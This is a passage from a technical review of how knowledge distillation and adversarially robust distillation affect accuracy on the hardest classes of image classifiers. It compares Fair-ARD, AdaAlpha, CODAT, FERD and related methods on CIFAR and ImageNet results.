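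Synthetic images may be less useful for training on some classes than on others, even when every class has the same number. The generator may produce convincing cars but poor cats, because it relies on the teacher's predictions to check whether an image belongs to the intended class. Li and colleagues argue from the remaining gap between classes that weak classes need more synthetic images, and they base their remedy partly on this idea. But the gap could equally be due to worse images for the weak classes, and adding more of them might not fix that.

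They also found that a student's robustness depends on which class an attack targets. For example, attacks could make a student misclassify planes as trucks more easily than as other classes. Robust accuracy on a class combines the results for all target classes into one number, so two students with the same robust accuracy on planes may misclassify them in different ways.

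## What distillation without attacks does to hard classes

If hard classes also lose accuracy in ordinary distillation, adversarial training cannot be the only cause of the gaps in robust students. Whether they do depends strongly on the dataset. In the most detailed study, distillation lowered accuracy on the hardest classes of ImageNet but raised it on the hardest classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most studies of adversarial distillation use the two CIFAR datasets.

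### The ten worst classes in ImageNet

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled students with networks of the same architecture trained only on true labels. This isolates the effect of distillation better than comparing a student with its larger teacher. The table gives the changes on ImageNet in percentage points.

| Teacher | Student | Average accuracy | Ten worst classes |
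|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

Average accuracy barely changes, but accuracy on the ten worst classes falls in all six pairs. This happens even though the teacher's soft labels have only 20% of the weight in the training loss.

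Lukasik and colleagues found no clear trend between these losses and the difference in architecture between student and teacher. ResNet-18 lost most (3.8 points) with another ResNet-18 as its teacher and least (1.0 point) with ResNet-50. If the losses came from a student being too small to imitate its teacher, they should be smallest in self-distillation, where both networks have the same architecture. Smaller networks did lose more in self-distillation, so the student's own size may matter even if the difference in architecture does not.

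The individual figures are imprecise. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the ten worst classes have only 500, and an accuracy near 23% has a standard error of about two points. The paper also gives three different losses for ResNet-50 self-distillation: 0.4 points in these results, 1.6 with a teacher trained to the end rather than stopped early, and about 3 in the introduction. It picks the ten worst classes separately for each network, so a lower value doesn't mean that the same ten classes got worse. Still, all six comparisons show a loss, which is unlikely to be chance even though some of them share a baseline.

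### Balanced and long-tailed data

On CIFAR, Lukasik and colleagues used ResNet-56 for both the teacher and the student, and trained the student only on the teacher's labels. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9% to 94.5%, and worst-class accuracy from 86.0% to 86.9%. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.2%, and accuracy on the ten worst classes from 52.1% to 54.7%. These results make it hard to attribute the class gaps in robust CIFAR-10 students to distillation alone.

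Distillation had a different effect on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest, which has about five. Average accuracy rose from 43.2% to 45.4%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. In a similar experiment, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell to zero after another round of distillation with the student as the teacher.

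A class's rarity alone does not predict whether distillation will harm it. On the long-tailed CIFAR-10, where even the rarest class has about 50 images, distillation raised worst-class accuracy from 60.3% to 64.7%. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a network can learn some classes from few examples, and that these classes may benefit from distillation.

Even the gains on balanced data may be small. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, trained each student on CIFAR-10 five times, both with and without a teacher, and chose settings using separate validation images. Distillation changed ResNet-18's average accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.13 points, depending on the teacher and method, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the study chose settings using the test images and found larger gains. The paper reports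 only averages, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the worst-class gain.

Results on photographs of diseased leaves also vary with the data. In *AgriKD* (2026), a small student outperformed its teacher on tomato and grape leaves. On potato leaves, it trailed the teacher by 0.41 points in accuracy and 1.03 points in macro F1, which weights every class equally. The larger gap in macro F1 suggests that the student fell furthest behind on rare or hard classes, but both gaps are small.

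### How a teacher's errors reach the student

To explain the losses, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of the long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and measured the teacher's average margin in each. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. In the five groups where the average margin was negative, the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. They concluded that the student copies the teacher's confident mistakes and can amplify them.

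The margins come from test images, but the student learns from the teacher's outputs on training images. A large teacher classifies most of those correctly, so the student receives few labels that are plainly wrong. It learns to generalize as the teacher does, including on classes where the teacher generalizes badly. A student trained on true labels would also struggle with rare classes, so a negative margin alone is not evidence that distillation did the harm. Better evidence comes from ImageNet, where the distilled student was less accurate on the hardest group of classes than the same network trained without a teacher.

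*PCoreSet* (2025) gives a formal version of the inheritance. Suppose that the teacher's outputs for some images of class $c$ cluster around a set of probabilities $\mu$. A student that fits its training targets closely will then produce outputs clustered around

$$\hat{\mu}=\lambda e_c+(1-\lambda)\mu,$$

where $e_c$ is the hard label and $\lambda$ is its weight in the loss. If the teacher gives some cat images an average of 0.4 for cat and 0.6 for dog, a weight of 0.5 on the true label brings the student to 0.7 for cat, which corrects the mistake. A weight of 0.1 gives only 0.46, and the student still answers "dog". Most adversarial distillation methods set this weight to zero, so nothing in the labels would correct such a mistake.

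### Relying less on the teacher for weak classes

The first remedy that Lukasik and colleagues propose, AdaAlpha, gives each class its own weight on the teacher. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha_y)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,S(x))+\alpha_y\,\mathrm{CE}(T(x),S(x)),$$

$$\alpha_y=\max\left(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{x|y}\left[T_y(x)-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{k\neq y}T_k(x)\right]\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of classes and $T_k(x)$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$. The expectation is an average over images of class $y$ that the teacher did not train on, because its outputs on its own training images would make it look too reliable.

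Since the probabilities sum to 1, the expression in square brackets equals $(L\,T_y(x)-1)/(L-1)$. With ten classes, an average probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives the teacher a weight of 0.89, and an average of 0.4 gives it 0.33. The weight reaches zero only at 0.1, the level of random guessing. A teacher that misclassifies most cats as dogs can therefore still influence how the student labels cats.

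The second remedy, AdaMargin, changes the cross-entropy so that some confusions cost more than others:

$$\log\left[1+\sum_{k\neq y}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_y}\,e^{f_k(x)-f_y(x)}\right],$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the student's logit for class $k$. With the weights from the example, the term for confusing a hard class with an easy one counts about 2.7 times as much as usual, and the term for the opposite confusion about 0.4 times. The ratio has no value when $\alpha_y$ is zero.

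The next table gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy on the ten worst classes.

| Data set | True labels alone (%) | Ordinary distillation (%) | AdaAlpha (%) | AdaMargin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.31 / 52.12 | 75.24 / 54.65 | 75.43 / 56.42 | 75.15 / 56.62 |
| ImageNet | 76.38 / 23.64 | 76.35 / 22.02 | 76.57 / 23.22 | 76.36 / 23.20 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 43.22 / 2.33 | 45.39 / 0.87 | 48.57 / 4.20 | training failed |

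On ImageNet, both remedies recovered most of what the ten worst classes lost. On CIFAR-10, however, AdaAlpha's worst-class accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary distillation (86.4% compared with 86.9%).

It matters which classes get which weight. When Lukasik and colleagues shuffled the weights among the classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst fell from 56.6% to 53.1%. Ignoring the teacher on the hardest tenth of the classes gave 55.8%, which differs from 56.6% by no more than the variation between runs, so a much cruder rule may work nearly as well.

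Some newer remedies adjust the labels for each image instead of each class. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) flattens the teacher's output on hard images and limits the total probability assigned to wrong classes.

### Temperature and the teacher's class pattern

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, counted how many classes distillation affects. They trained five teachers, five distilled students and five students without a teacher, and divided each network's accuracy on a class by its overall accuracy. If distillation changed accuracy on every class by the same proportion, this ratio would stay the same. They counted a class as affected if a Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave a p-value of 0.05 or less.

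| Data set and networks | Comparison | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 to ResNet-20 | Distilled student and student without a teacher | 5 | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 to ResNet-20 | Distilled student and teacher | 15 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | Distilled student and student without a teacher | 77 | 190 | 408 | 223 |
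| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | Distilled student and teacher | 314 | 218 | 86 | 238 |

As the temperature (T) rises to 10 on ImageNet, the student's class pattern becomes less like that of a network trained without a teacher and more like the teacher's. The flatter soft labels make it clearer to the student which wrong classes the teacher assigns higher probabilities. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced disagreements between teacher and student, particularly over cats and dogs.

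The trend reverses at temperatures of 30 and 40. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute this to soft labels that are nearly uniform and carry little information. The loss printed in their paper lacks the factor $\tau^2$ that normally keeps the teacher's influence steady as the temperature changes. If their code lacked it too, the true labels would have dominated at high temperatures, which could also explain the reversal.

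A threshold of 0.05 would flag about 5 of 100 classes, or 50 of 1,000, even if distillation had no effect. The paper reports no correction for testing so many classes. The 5 classes flagged on CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 2 are no more than chance would produce, but the 408 flagged on ImageNet are far more. On CIFAR-10, no comparison flagged more than one class.

These counts cannot show whether hard classes lose accuracy, because a class that gains counts the same as one that loses. It is also not always harmful for a student to resemble its teacher. In a test on photographs of faces, error rates differed between age groups by 4.7 points for the teacher and 6.1 points for a student trained alone. Distillation at a temperature of 10 reduced the student's difference to 5.0 points.

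### A teacher with an unusual weakness

A student can be weak on the same classes as its teacher without having inherited that weakness. To avoid this problem, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, gave the teacher a weakness that the student's own data would not produce. Both networks classified faces by gender. The teacher trained on 4,000 images from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh, called Race 3. The student's data had 2,000 images of Race 3, more than of any other group. Both networks were ResNet-20s, so the student was no smaller than its teacher.

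The teacher was more accurate than the student on average but relatively poor on Race 3. When trained alone, the student was about equally accurate on all groups. Distillation raised its overall accuracy but helped least on Race 3, so the new unevenness must have come through the teacher's labels. However, the experiment compared groups of people within two classes, and distillation still improved accuracy on Race 3.

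### Network size in newer studies

The finding that a larger size difference between teacher and student does no clear harm may not hold generally. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied misleading cues in images and text, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. For images, they measured accuracy on the combination of class and cue with the lowest accuracy. Students relied on such cues more than their teachers did, and the difference grew as the networks became less similar in size. With standard training and the smallest student, a larger teacher widened the gap between accuracy on ordinary and hard test data from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

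On text data, Cheng and colleagues instead compared distilled students with the same networks trained without a teacher. Accuracy on the hard test data differed by at most about one point, so much of the gap between student and teacher may come from the student's smaller size.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, separate the two causes in a mathematical model. Their teacher cannot represent one factor in the true task. As this factor becomes more important, the student's error on the task rises, even though it imitates the teacher equally well. Low accuracy despite close imitation suggests a problem with the teacher, whereas poor imitation suggests that the student is too small. The model concerns average error, but one could apply the same test to each class.

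### Applying the findings to robust students

For hard classes, robust distillation on CIFAR-10 falls between the gains from ordinary distillation on balanced CIFAR and the losses on ImageNet. RSLAD makes a ResNet-18 two or three points more robust on average than TRADES does, but leaves its worst class about the same. Robust CIFAR-10 teachers misclassify most attacked images of cats, and in this respect they resemble the weaker teachers that Lukasik and colleagues studied. Confident mistakes might therefore pass to robust students too, but Lukasik and colleagues tested only ordinary networks. A direct test would measure the robust teacher's margin for each class on the images it labels for the student, which are clean in RSLAD and attacked in AdaAD.

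AdaAlpha may be harder to transfer, because it replaces the teacher's labels with true labels on weak classes. In ARD, a weight of only 5% on the true labels of all classes lowered MobileNetV2's robust accuracy by about four points. Other methods keep the teacher's labels and adjust their temperature for each class.

The effect of temperature is also uncertain. ARD uses a temperature of 30 and RSLAD a temperature of 1, yet RSLAD's student stays closer to its teacher's accuracy on most classes. The two methods also differ in their attacks and losses, so this does not contradict Mohammadshahi and Ioannou. Training one method at several temperatures and measuring each class's accuracy under AutoAttack would give a clearer answer.

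Some evidence suggests that ordinary distillation passes on specific adversarial weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues made attacked images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher and tested them on ResNet-18 students. The images fooled students trained alone 44.2% of the time and students trained on that teacher's soft labels 52.0% of the time. With a different pair of networks, distillation raised the rate by only 1.5 points when the images were made to fool an unrelated network, so the distilled students were not simply easier to fool. Ojha and colleagues did not break these results down by class, and none of their teachers was adversarially trained.

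## Experiments that give hard classes more weight or more data

Most methods of robust distillation minimize the average loss over images, so a cat image counts as much as a car image. A direct way to help hard classes is to give their images more weight in the loss or to train on more of them. Both approaches leave the teacher's soft labels unchanged, unlike the method of Zhao and colleagues, which gives each class its own temperature. On CIFAR-10, these two approaches have raised the worst-class accuracy of small networks under AutoAttack by up to 13.5 points, often with little effect on average accuracy.

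### How Fair-ARD sets its class weights

Yue and colleagues based their method, Fair-ARD, on the idea that images close to the decision boundary are the hardest to protect. They can't measure that distance directly because a deep network's boundary is too complicated, so they count PGD steps instead.

1. During training, PGD attacks each image in up to ten steps. Fair-ARD records the step at which the student first misclassifies the image, or ten if it never does.
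2. It averages these counts over all images of class $c$, which gives $\kappa_c$. A low average means a hard class.
3. It turns the averages into weights whose mean over the $C$ classes is 1:

$$\omega_c=\frac{\kappa_c^{-\beta}}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\kappa_j^{-\beta}}.$$

4. During the next pass over the training images, it multiplies ARD's loss on every image by the weight of the image's class.

Suppose PGD needs 5 steps on average to fool the student on cats and 9 on cars. With $\beta=2$, cats get $(9/5)^2\approx3.2$ times the weight of cars. If these were the only two classes, the weights would be about 1.53 for cats and 0.47 for cars. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives every class a weight of 1, which is ordinary ARD.

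The weights change only once per pass, because computing a class average requires all the images of the class. In a CIFAR-10 run they fluctuated at first and then settled, staying between about 0.4 and 2.0. Computing them lengthened a pass from 130 to 155 seconds and used no noticeable extra memory.

Earlier methods judged a class by the share of its images that resist the attack. That measure treats an image that fails at the first step the same as one that fails at the ninth, while the step count distinguishes them. But the count stops at ten, so an image that PGD fools on the tenth step scores the same as one it could not fool in a hundred. The average count is therefore a poor measure of how safe the easy classes are.

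### Results with four distillation methods

Yue and colleagues added these weights to ARD, IAD, RSLAD and MTARD. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, followed by worst-class accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-18, equal weights (%) | ResNet-18, class weights (%) | MobileNetV2, equal weights (%) | MobileNetV2, class weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.05 / 16.9 | 49.13 / 29.2 | 48.20 / 18.6 | 48.03 / 24.0 |
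| IAD | 48.95 / 18.6 | 49.28 / 25.6 | 48.02 / 17.4 | 47.72 / 27.1 |
| RSLAD | 51.18 / 20.9 | 51.23 / 25.1 | 49.93 / 19.6 | 50.22 / 26.3 |
| MTARD | 46.10 / 16.1 | 50.60 / 22.6 | 39.42 / 9.8 | 49.66 / 22.8 |

Worst-class accuracy under attack rises in all eight comparisons. Even the smallest gain, 4.2 points, is about twice the standard error of such a difference. In six of the eight, the student's worst-class accuracy exceeds that of its much larger teacher, which is 23.3%. Part of the gain also appears on clean images, where the ARD student's worst-class accuracy rises from 61.0% to 68.1% while its average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points.

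Adding class weights to MTARD lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.14% to 81.98% and its worst-class accuracy on clean images from 69.8% to 62.1%. These results are close to those of a student with a single robust teacher, so the weights largely cancel the benefit of MTARD's ordinary teacher, which is meant to keep clean accuracy high. Yue and colleagues suggest that the class weights shift the balance between the two teachers towards the robust one.

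Yue and colleagues chose $\beta=2$ by trying several values with ARD on ResNet-18, then used it in all their other experiments. The 12.3-point gain also comes from ARD on ResNet-18. If they compared the values on test images, the 29.2% is somewhat optimistic. A later paper does report lower scores for Fair-ARD.

They searched values from 0 to 3. Every value above zero gave higher robustness on the worst class than ARD did. The best result came at 2, and they attribute the decline at 3 to unstable training when the weights differ too much. Average robustness varied by only about one point, dipping below ARD's for small values and rising slightly above it for values greater than 1.

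The exact formula matters less than the size of the weight differences it creates. A linear rule, $1-\kappa_c/11$, gives a class that averages 5 steps 3.0 times the weight of one that averages 9. It reached a worst-class accuracy of 27.0% and an average accuracy of 48.97%, close to Fair-ARD's usual rule. A steeper S-shaped rule, which gives the first class about 28 times the weight of the second, reached 26.6% and 48.58%.

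The gain also held across five robust teachers, from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16. The weights raised the ARD student's worst-class accuracy by 5.3 to 12.3 points and changed its average accuracy by less than half a point. But a teacher with higher worst-class accuracy did not always produce a student with higher worst-class accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16 scored 29.2% on its weakest class and its student scored 26.2%, while the usual teacher scored 23.3% and its student scored 29.2%.

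### Weaker results on other data sets

On CIFAR-100, the weights raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2% with IAD and from 2% to 3% with RSLAD on ResNet-18. Each gain is one test image, and the standard deviations of these accuracies over five runs were about 0.5 to 0.7 points. The gains looked larger under PGD, where Fair-IAD reached 6% and IAD reached 2%. Many of the 100 classes have almost no robustness, which leaves little to redistribute. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the weakest fifth of the classes rose from 1.15% to 1.60%.

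With the weights, IAD improved much more on SVHN under PGD than under AutoAttack. Under PGD, its average rose from 58.2% to 68.1% and its worst class from 25.8% to 41.1%. Under AutoAttack, the average rose only from 43.6% to 44.6% and the worst class from 20.1% to 24.1%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from images that the model classifies correctly under PGD but not under AutoAttack.

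### Adding FRL, FAT and CFA to ARD

Researchers had already developed several ways to correct unequal robustness between classes in adversarial training without a teacher. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), from *To be Robust or to be Fair*, fine-tunes a network that is already robust. When a class exceeds a set limit on the differences between classes, FRL raises that class's loss weight or adjusts the margin around its images. Fair Adversarial Training (FAT), by Ma and colleagues, controls the variance of the adversarial loss between classes. CFA sets each class's perturbation limit and regularization strength from that class's robust accuracy on validation images, and keeps a running average of the network's parameters.

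Yue and colleagues combined ARD with each of these on ResNet-18, and also with GAIRAT, an older method that weights individual images. The table lists average accuracy followed by worst-class accuracy.

| Method | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 51.65 / 21.6 | 49.05 / 16.9 |
| CFA-ARD | 52.43 / 25.0 | 49.73 / 20.0 |
| FRL-ARD | 50.24 / 28.6 | 47.84 / 23.9 |
| FAT-ARD | 51.11 / 31.0 | 48.22 / 25.9 |
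| Fair-ARD | 52.05 / 33.2 | 49.13 / 29.2 |
| GAIR-ARD | 50.00 / 32.6 | 40.88 / 18.9 |

CFA-ARD has the highest average but gains only about three points on its worst class. FRL-ARD and FAT-ARD help the worst class more but lower the average by about one point. Fair-ARD does best on the worst class, leading FAT-ARD, the next best, by 3.3 points. The larger lead of 5.3 points given in the paper's abstract is over FRL-ARD.

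The ranking partly changes without a teacher. When Yue and colleagues added the same corrections to TRADES, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 21.2% to 25.9% with their own step-count weights, 24.9% with FRL and 22.1% with FAT. FRL's result was within ten test images of theirs, but it lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, while their weights lowered it by 0.8. The step-count weights therefore also work without distillation, though they helped less with TRADES than with ARD.

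### Why weights for individual images failed

GAIR-ARD's worst-class accuracy is almost as high as Fair-ARD's under PGD, but it drops from 32.6% to 18.9% under AutoAttack. Its average accuracy drops by nine points, compared with three for Fair-ARD. GAIRAT's weights also raised the worst-class accuracy of TRADES to 38.8% under PGD, but it was only 12.1% under AutoAttack.

GAIRAT also uses step counts, but without averaging them over a class, and it converts them with a much steeper function:

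$$\omega=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh\left(5\left(1-\tfrac{2d}{10}\right)\right)\right],$$

where $d$ is the step at which PGD first fools the network on the image. An image that PGD fools in one step gets about 22,000 times the weight of an image that survives all ten. Yue and colleagues found that the weights during training did differ by several orders of magnitude. They suspect that this leads to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer guide attacks to its weak points.

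The results under C&W support this. C&W is also a gradient attack, and it already lowers GAIR-ARD's average to 42.69%. A gradient attack with a different loss can therefore find most of the successful attacks that PGD missed. One likely cause is that images that the model classifies correctly under PGD contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so training does not protect them against other attacks.

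Averaging over a class prevents this because every class contains both easy and hard images. With averages between 5 and 9, the weights differ by at most a factor of 3.2 at $\beta=2$. But averaging alone is not enough. When Yue and colleagues applied GAIRAT's steep function to class averages, the student's average accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 43.62% and its worst class reached only 22.6%.

### Training for the worst class without a teacher

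Another line of work changes the objective from the average loss to the loss of the worst class:

$$\min_\theta\max_k R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss on attacked images of class $k$. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, treat this as a repeated game. One player adjusts the network to lower the loss, and the other adjusts the class weights to raise it. After each round, the classes with the highest losses gain weight. Their aim was to avoid the large drops in average robustness that they saw in earlier corrections.

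CODAT, the method that *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* proposes, looks for the most damaging class weights within a fixed distance of equal weights. The distance is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which adds up the squared differences from equal weights. This problem has an exact solution for $K$ classes:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k-\bar{R}}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}\right).$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\mathrm{sd}(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the class losses, and $\eta$ limits how far the weights may move. With $\eta=0.25$, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean gets twice the normal weight. Inserting these weights into the training loss turns it into

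$$\bar{R}+\sqrt{\eta}\;\mathrm{sd}(R),$$

so CODAT amounts to penalizing the spread between classes. No separate algorithm has to update the weights.

The weights depend only on how many standard deviations a class's loss lies from the mean. Small differences in loss between classes therefore produce the same weights as large differences in the same proportions. A large $\eta$ can also make weights negative. At $\eta=1$, this happens to any class whose loss is more than one standard deviation below the mean, and training would then try to raise that loss. The paper reports that training often fails at large values of $\eta$ and attributes this to overly cautious optimization, but negative weights could be another reason.

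CODAT was tested on ResNet-18, so its results are relevant to small students. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had an average accuracy of 47.01% and a worst-class accuracy of 18.8%. CODAT reached 46.57% and 32.3%, and WAT reached 46.80% and 30.9%. Both protect the worst class slightly better than Fair-ARD, which uses a teacher, but Fair-ARD's average is more than two points higher.

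CODAT also raises worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 1% to 2%, a gain of one test image. Yet it scores higher on the paper's summary measure for CIFAR-100 (2.81) than for CIFAR-10 (2.03), where the worst class gained 135 images. The measure combines the relative rise in worst-class accuracy with the relative fall in average accuracy, and going from one correct image to two counts as a 100% rise.

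*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) presents BAT, which changes the attacks instead of the loss weights. It sets the attack strength separately for each class so that the attacked images land close to the decision boundary. It also discourages attacks from repeatedly pushing a class towards the same wrong class. The reported gains on the worst class are 5 to 10 points. In the later comparison with CODAT, BAT had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 86.46% on average and 75.2% on the worst class. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 44.90% on average but only 21.9% on the worst class.

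FairAT, by Mou and colleagues, creates more varied versions of individual hard images rather than giving them extreme weights. On CIFAR-10, it raised average robustness by 2.13 points and worst-class robustness by 4.50 points, but the network was a WideResNet-28-10, which is closer in size to the usual teachers than to the students. Shah and colleagues list several other recent corrections, including one that acts on how the network confuses classes under attack, all of which also require changes to training.

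### Synthesizing more images of weak classes

Another option is data-free distillation, in which a generator produces the training images and can make more of some classes than of others. Li and colleagues use this in FERD, a method from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 that changes three parts of the procedure.

FERD's first change is to the number of images per class. It attacks the synthetic images with PGD, measures the teacher's margin on each attacked image, and averages the margins by class. A softmax over the negated averages sets each class's share of the next images. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the weakest class reached a share of 31.4%, compared with 10% under equal sampling. Because the margins come from the teacher, FERD favours the classes on which the teacher is weak, whether or not the student is also weak on them.

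FERD also changes the content of the images. A non-robust feature helps to predict the class but changes easily under attack. To find such features, FERD adds noise to the channels of the teacher's last convolutional layer and learns how much noise each channel tolerates before the prediction suffers. It treats channels that tolerate little noise as non-robust. The generator then learns to make images for which these channels, used alone, predict all classes with about equal probability. This is meant to prevent the non-robust features from making one particular wrong class an easier target for attacks.

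Finally, FERD spreads its attacks over many wrong classes, an idea that BAT had introduced for ordinary adversarial training. The attack maximizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x)\,\|\,T(x')\right)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,T(x')\right),$$

where $U$ gives every class the same probability. The first term moves the teacher's output away from its clean prediction, and the second penalizes outputs that favour one class. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5. At 0.7 or 0.9, the penalty weakened the attack so much that the student's overall robustness fell.

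The FERD paper compared FERD on CIFAR-10 with the five data-free methods whose class gaps it had measured. The next table gives the AutoAttack results for FERD and for DFHL, the strongest of the five.

| Student and method | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DFHL | 36.37 | 18.5 | 0.369 |
| ResNet-18, FERD | 39.33 | 19.6 | 0.337 |
| MobileNetV2, DFHL | 32.60 | 13.7 | 0.388 |
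| MobileNetV2, FERD | 38.02 | 20.1 | 0.307 |

MobileNetV2 gains 6.4 points on its worst class, but ResNet-18 gains only 1.1 points, or 11 test images, which could be chance. ResNet-18's lower NSD comes almost entirely from its higher average, since its standard deviation barely changes, from 13.4 points with DFHL to 13.3 with FERD. MobileNetV2's standard deviation falls from 12.6 to 11.7 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes rose from 1.7% for the best earlier method to 4.4% on ResNet-18, and from 0.4% to 1.9% on MobileNetV2.

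Li and colleagues removed parts of FERD to see what each contributes. They report results on clean images and under PGD attack, with ResNet-18 as the student.

| Version | Clean, average / worst class (%) | PGD, average / worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full FERD | 79.86 / 68.2 | 55.10 / 38.6 |
| Equal class shares | 80.47 / 63.8 | 54.38 / 34.6 |
| No feature suppression | 79.06 / 67.3 | 54.03 / 37.5 |
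| No spreading of attacks | 78.75 / 65.8 | 54.19 / 37.4 |
| Neither suppression nor spreading | 78.18 / 62.7 | 53.46 / 36.2 |

Producing more images of weak classes raises worst-class accuracy the most, by 4.0 points under PGD. Suppression and spreading together add 2.4 points. FERD's worst-class accuracy drops from 38.6% under PGD to 19.6% under AutoAttack, so the 4.0-point gain may not hold under the stronger attack. Repeating the ablation with AutoAttack would show which parts make the student more robust.

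### Distillation when some classes are rare

A class can also be weak because it has few training images. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) analyses two equally spread classes, one of them $r$ times as common as the other. The best boundary moves towards the rare class, because errors on that class add less to the average error. It moves further in adversarial training, because the attack in effect brings the two classes closer together. With $r=5$, two input values, class centres at +1 and −1 for each, and a perturbation of 0.5, the paper's formulas give the rare class a robust error of 44.5% after standard training and 66.7% after adversarial training.

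The same reversal appeared on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, where adversarial training made the network more robust overall but less robust on the rarest class than standard training did. This test used a perturbation limit of 2/255. At the usual 8/255, a network with standard training has almost no robustness on any class.

Their remedy begins with a balanced training set, which repeats images of rare classes and drops images of common ones. A teacher trains adversarially on this set for 30 passes. The student has the same architecture as the teacher and trains for 100 passes on the full, unbalanced data. Its loss has a distillation term, which matches the student's output on attacked images to the teacher's output on clean ones, and a classification term called balanced softmax. Balanced softmax raises the logits of common classes during training, so the network has to produce higher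 logits for rare classes.

Cho and colleagues report a gain of 20.3 points on the rarest class under PGD for ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class is 50 times as frequent as the rarest. That figure compares networks at the end of training, when the earlier methods suffer from robust overfitting. If each method uses its best checkpoint, the gain is only 3.8 points (36.9% compared with 33.1%). Average accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 32.45% to 34.32%, but Cho and colleagues tested the rarest class only with PGD.

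The rare class in this experiment is truck, the last class in CIFAR-10's usual order. Truck is among the easiest classes when the data are balanced, yet plain adversarial training protected only 1.0% of truck images here. The method therefore restores robustness to a class that lacked images, but it may not help as much with cats, which are hard even with 5,000 images. Cho and colleagues leave class difficulty to future work.

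Their comparison of teachers is more relevant to small students. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the teacher from the balanced set had the lowest overall robustness of the four they compared (14.94% under PGD) but the highest on the ten rarest classes (14.1%). It produced the best student, with 22.42% overall and 17.9% on the rarest classes. A teacher can therefore pass on its strengths on particular classes even when it is weak on average. However, the teacher and student were the same size, so the experiment does not show whether a much smaller student would benefit as much.

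### What the other classes lose

CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in every class, so the ten class accuracies add up to ten times the average. Fair-ARD's weights raise this sum by 0.8 points under AutoAttack, from 490.5 to 491.3. Cats, the weakest class under ARD, must gain at least 12.3 points to reach the new minimum of 29.2%. The other nine classes therefore lose at least 11.5 points in total, or about 1.3 points each on average.

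Accuracy on birds and deer can hardly have fallen, because ARD's student scored 29.3% and 30.6% on them, just above the new minimum. The loss must have come mainly from dogs, which resemble cats, or from the six easier classes, whose weights Fair-ARD reduces. The next table gives the same calculation for other corrections for ResNet-18, using the AutoAttack results from Yue and colleagues and from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*.

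| Correction | Compared with | Change in average (points) | Change in worst class (points) | Minimum mean loss on the other nine classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-ARD | ARD | +0.08 | +12.3 | 1.3 |
| FAT-ARD | ARD | −0.83 | +9.0 | 1.9 |
| FRL-ARD | ARD | −1.21 | +7.0 | 2.1 |
| CFA-ARD | ARD | +0.68 | +3.1 | 0 |
| Fair-RSLAD | RSLAD | +0.05 | +4.2 | 0.4 |
| WAT | Adversarial training | −0.21 | +12.1 | 1.6 |
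| CODAT | Adversarial training | −0.44 | +13.5 | 2.0 |
| BAT | Adversarial training | −2.11 | +3.1 | 2.7 |

The weakest class thus gains twelve or thirteen points, while the other nine lose one or two. BAT has a poor trade-off, since the other classes lose almost as much on average as the weakest one gains.

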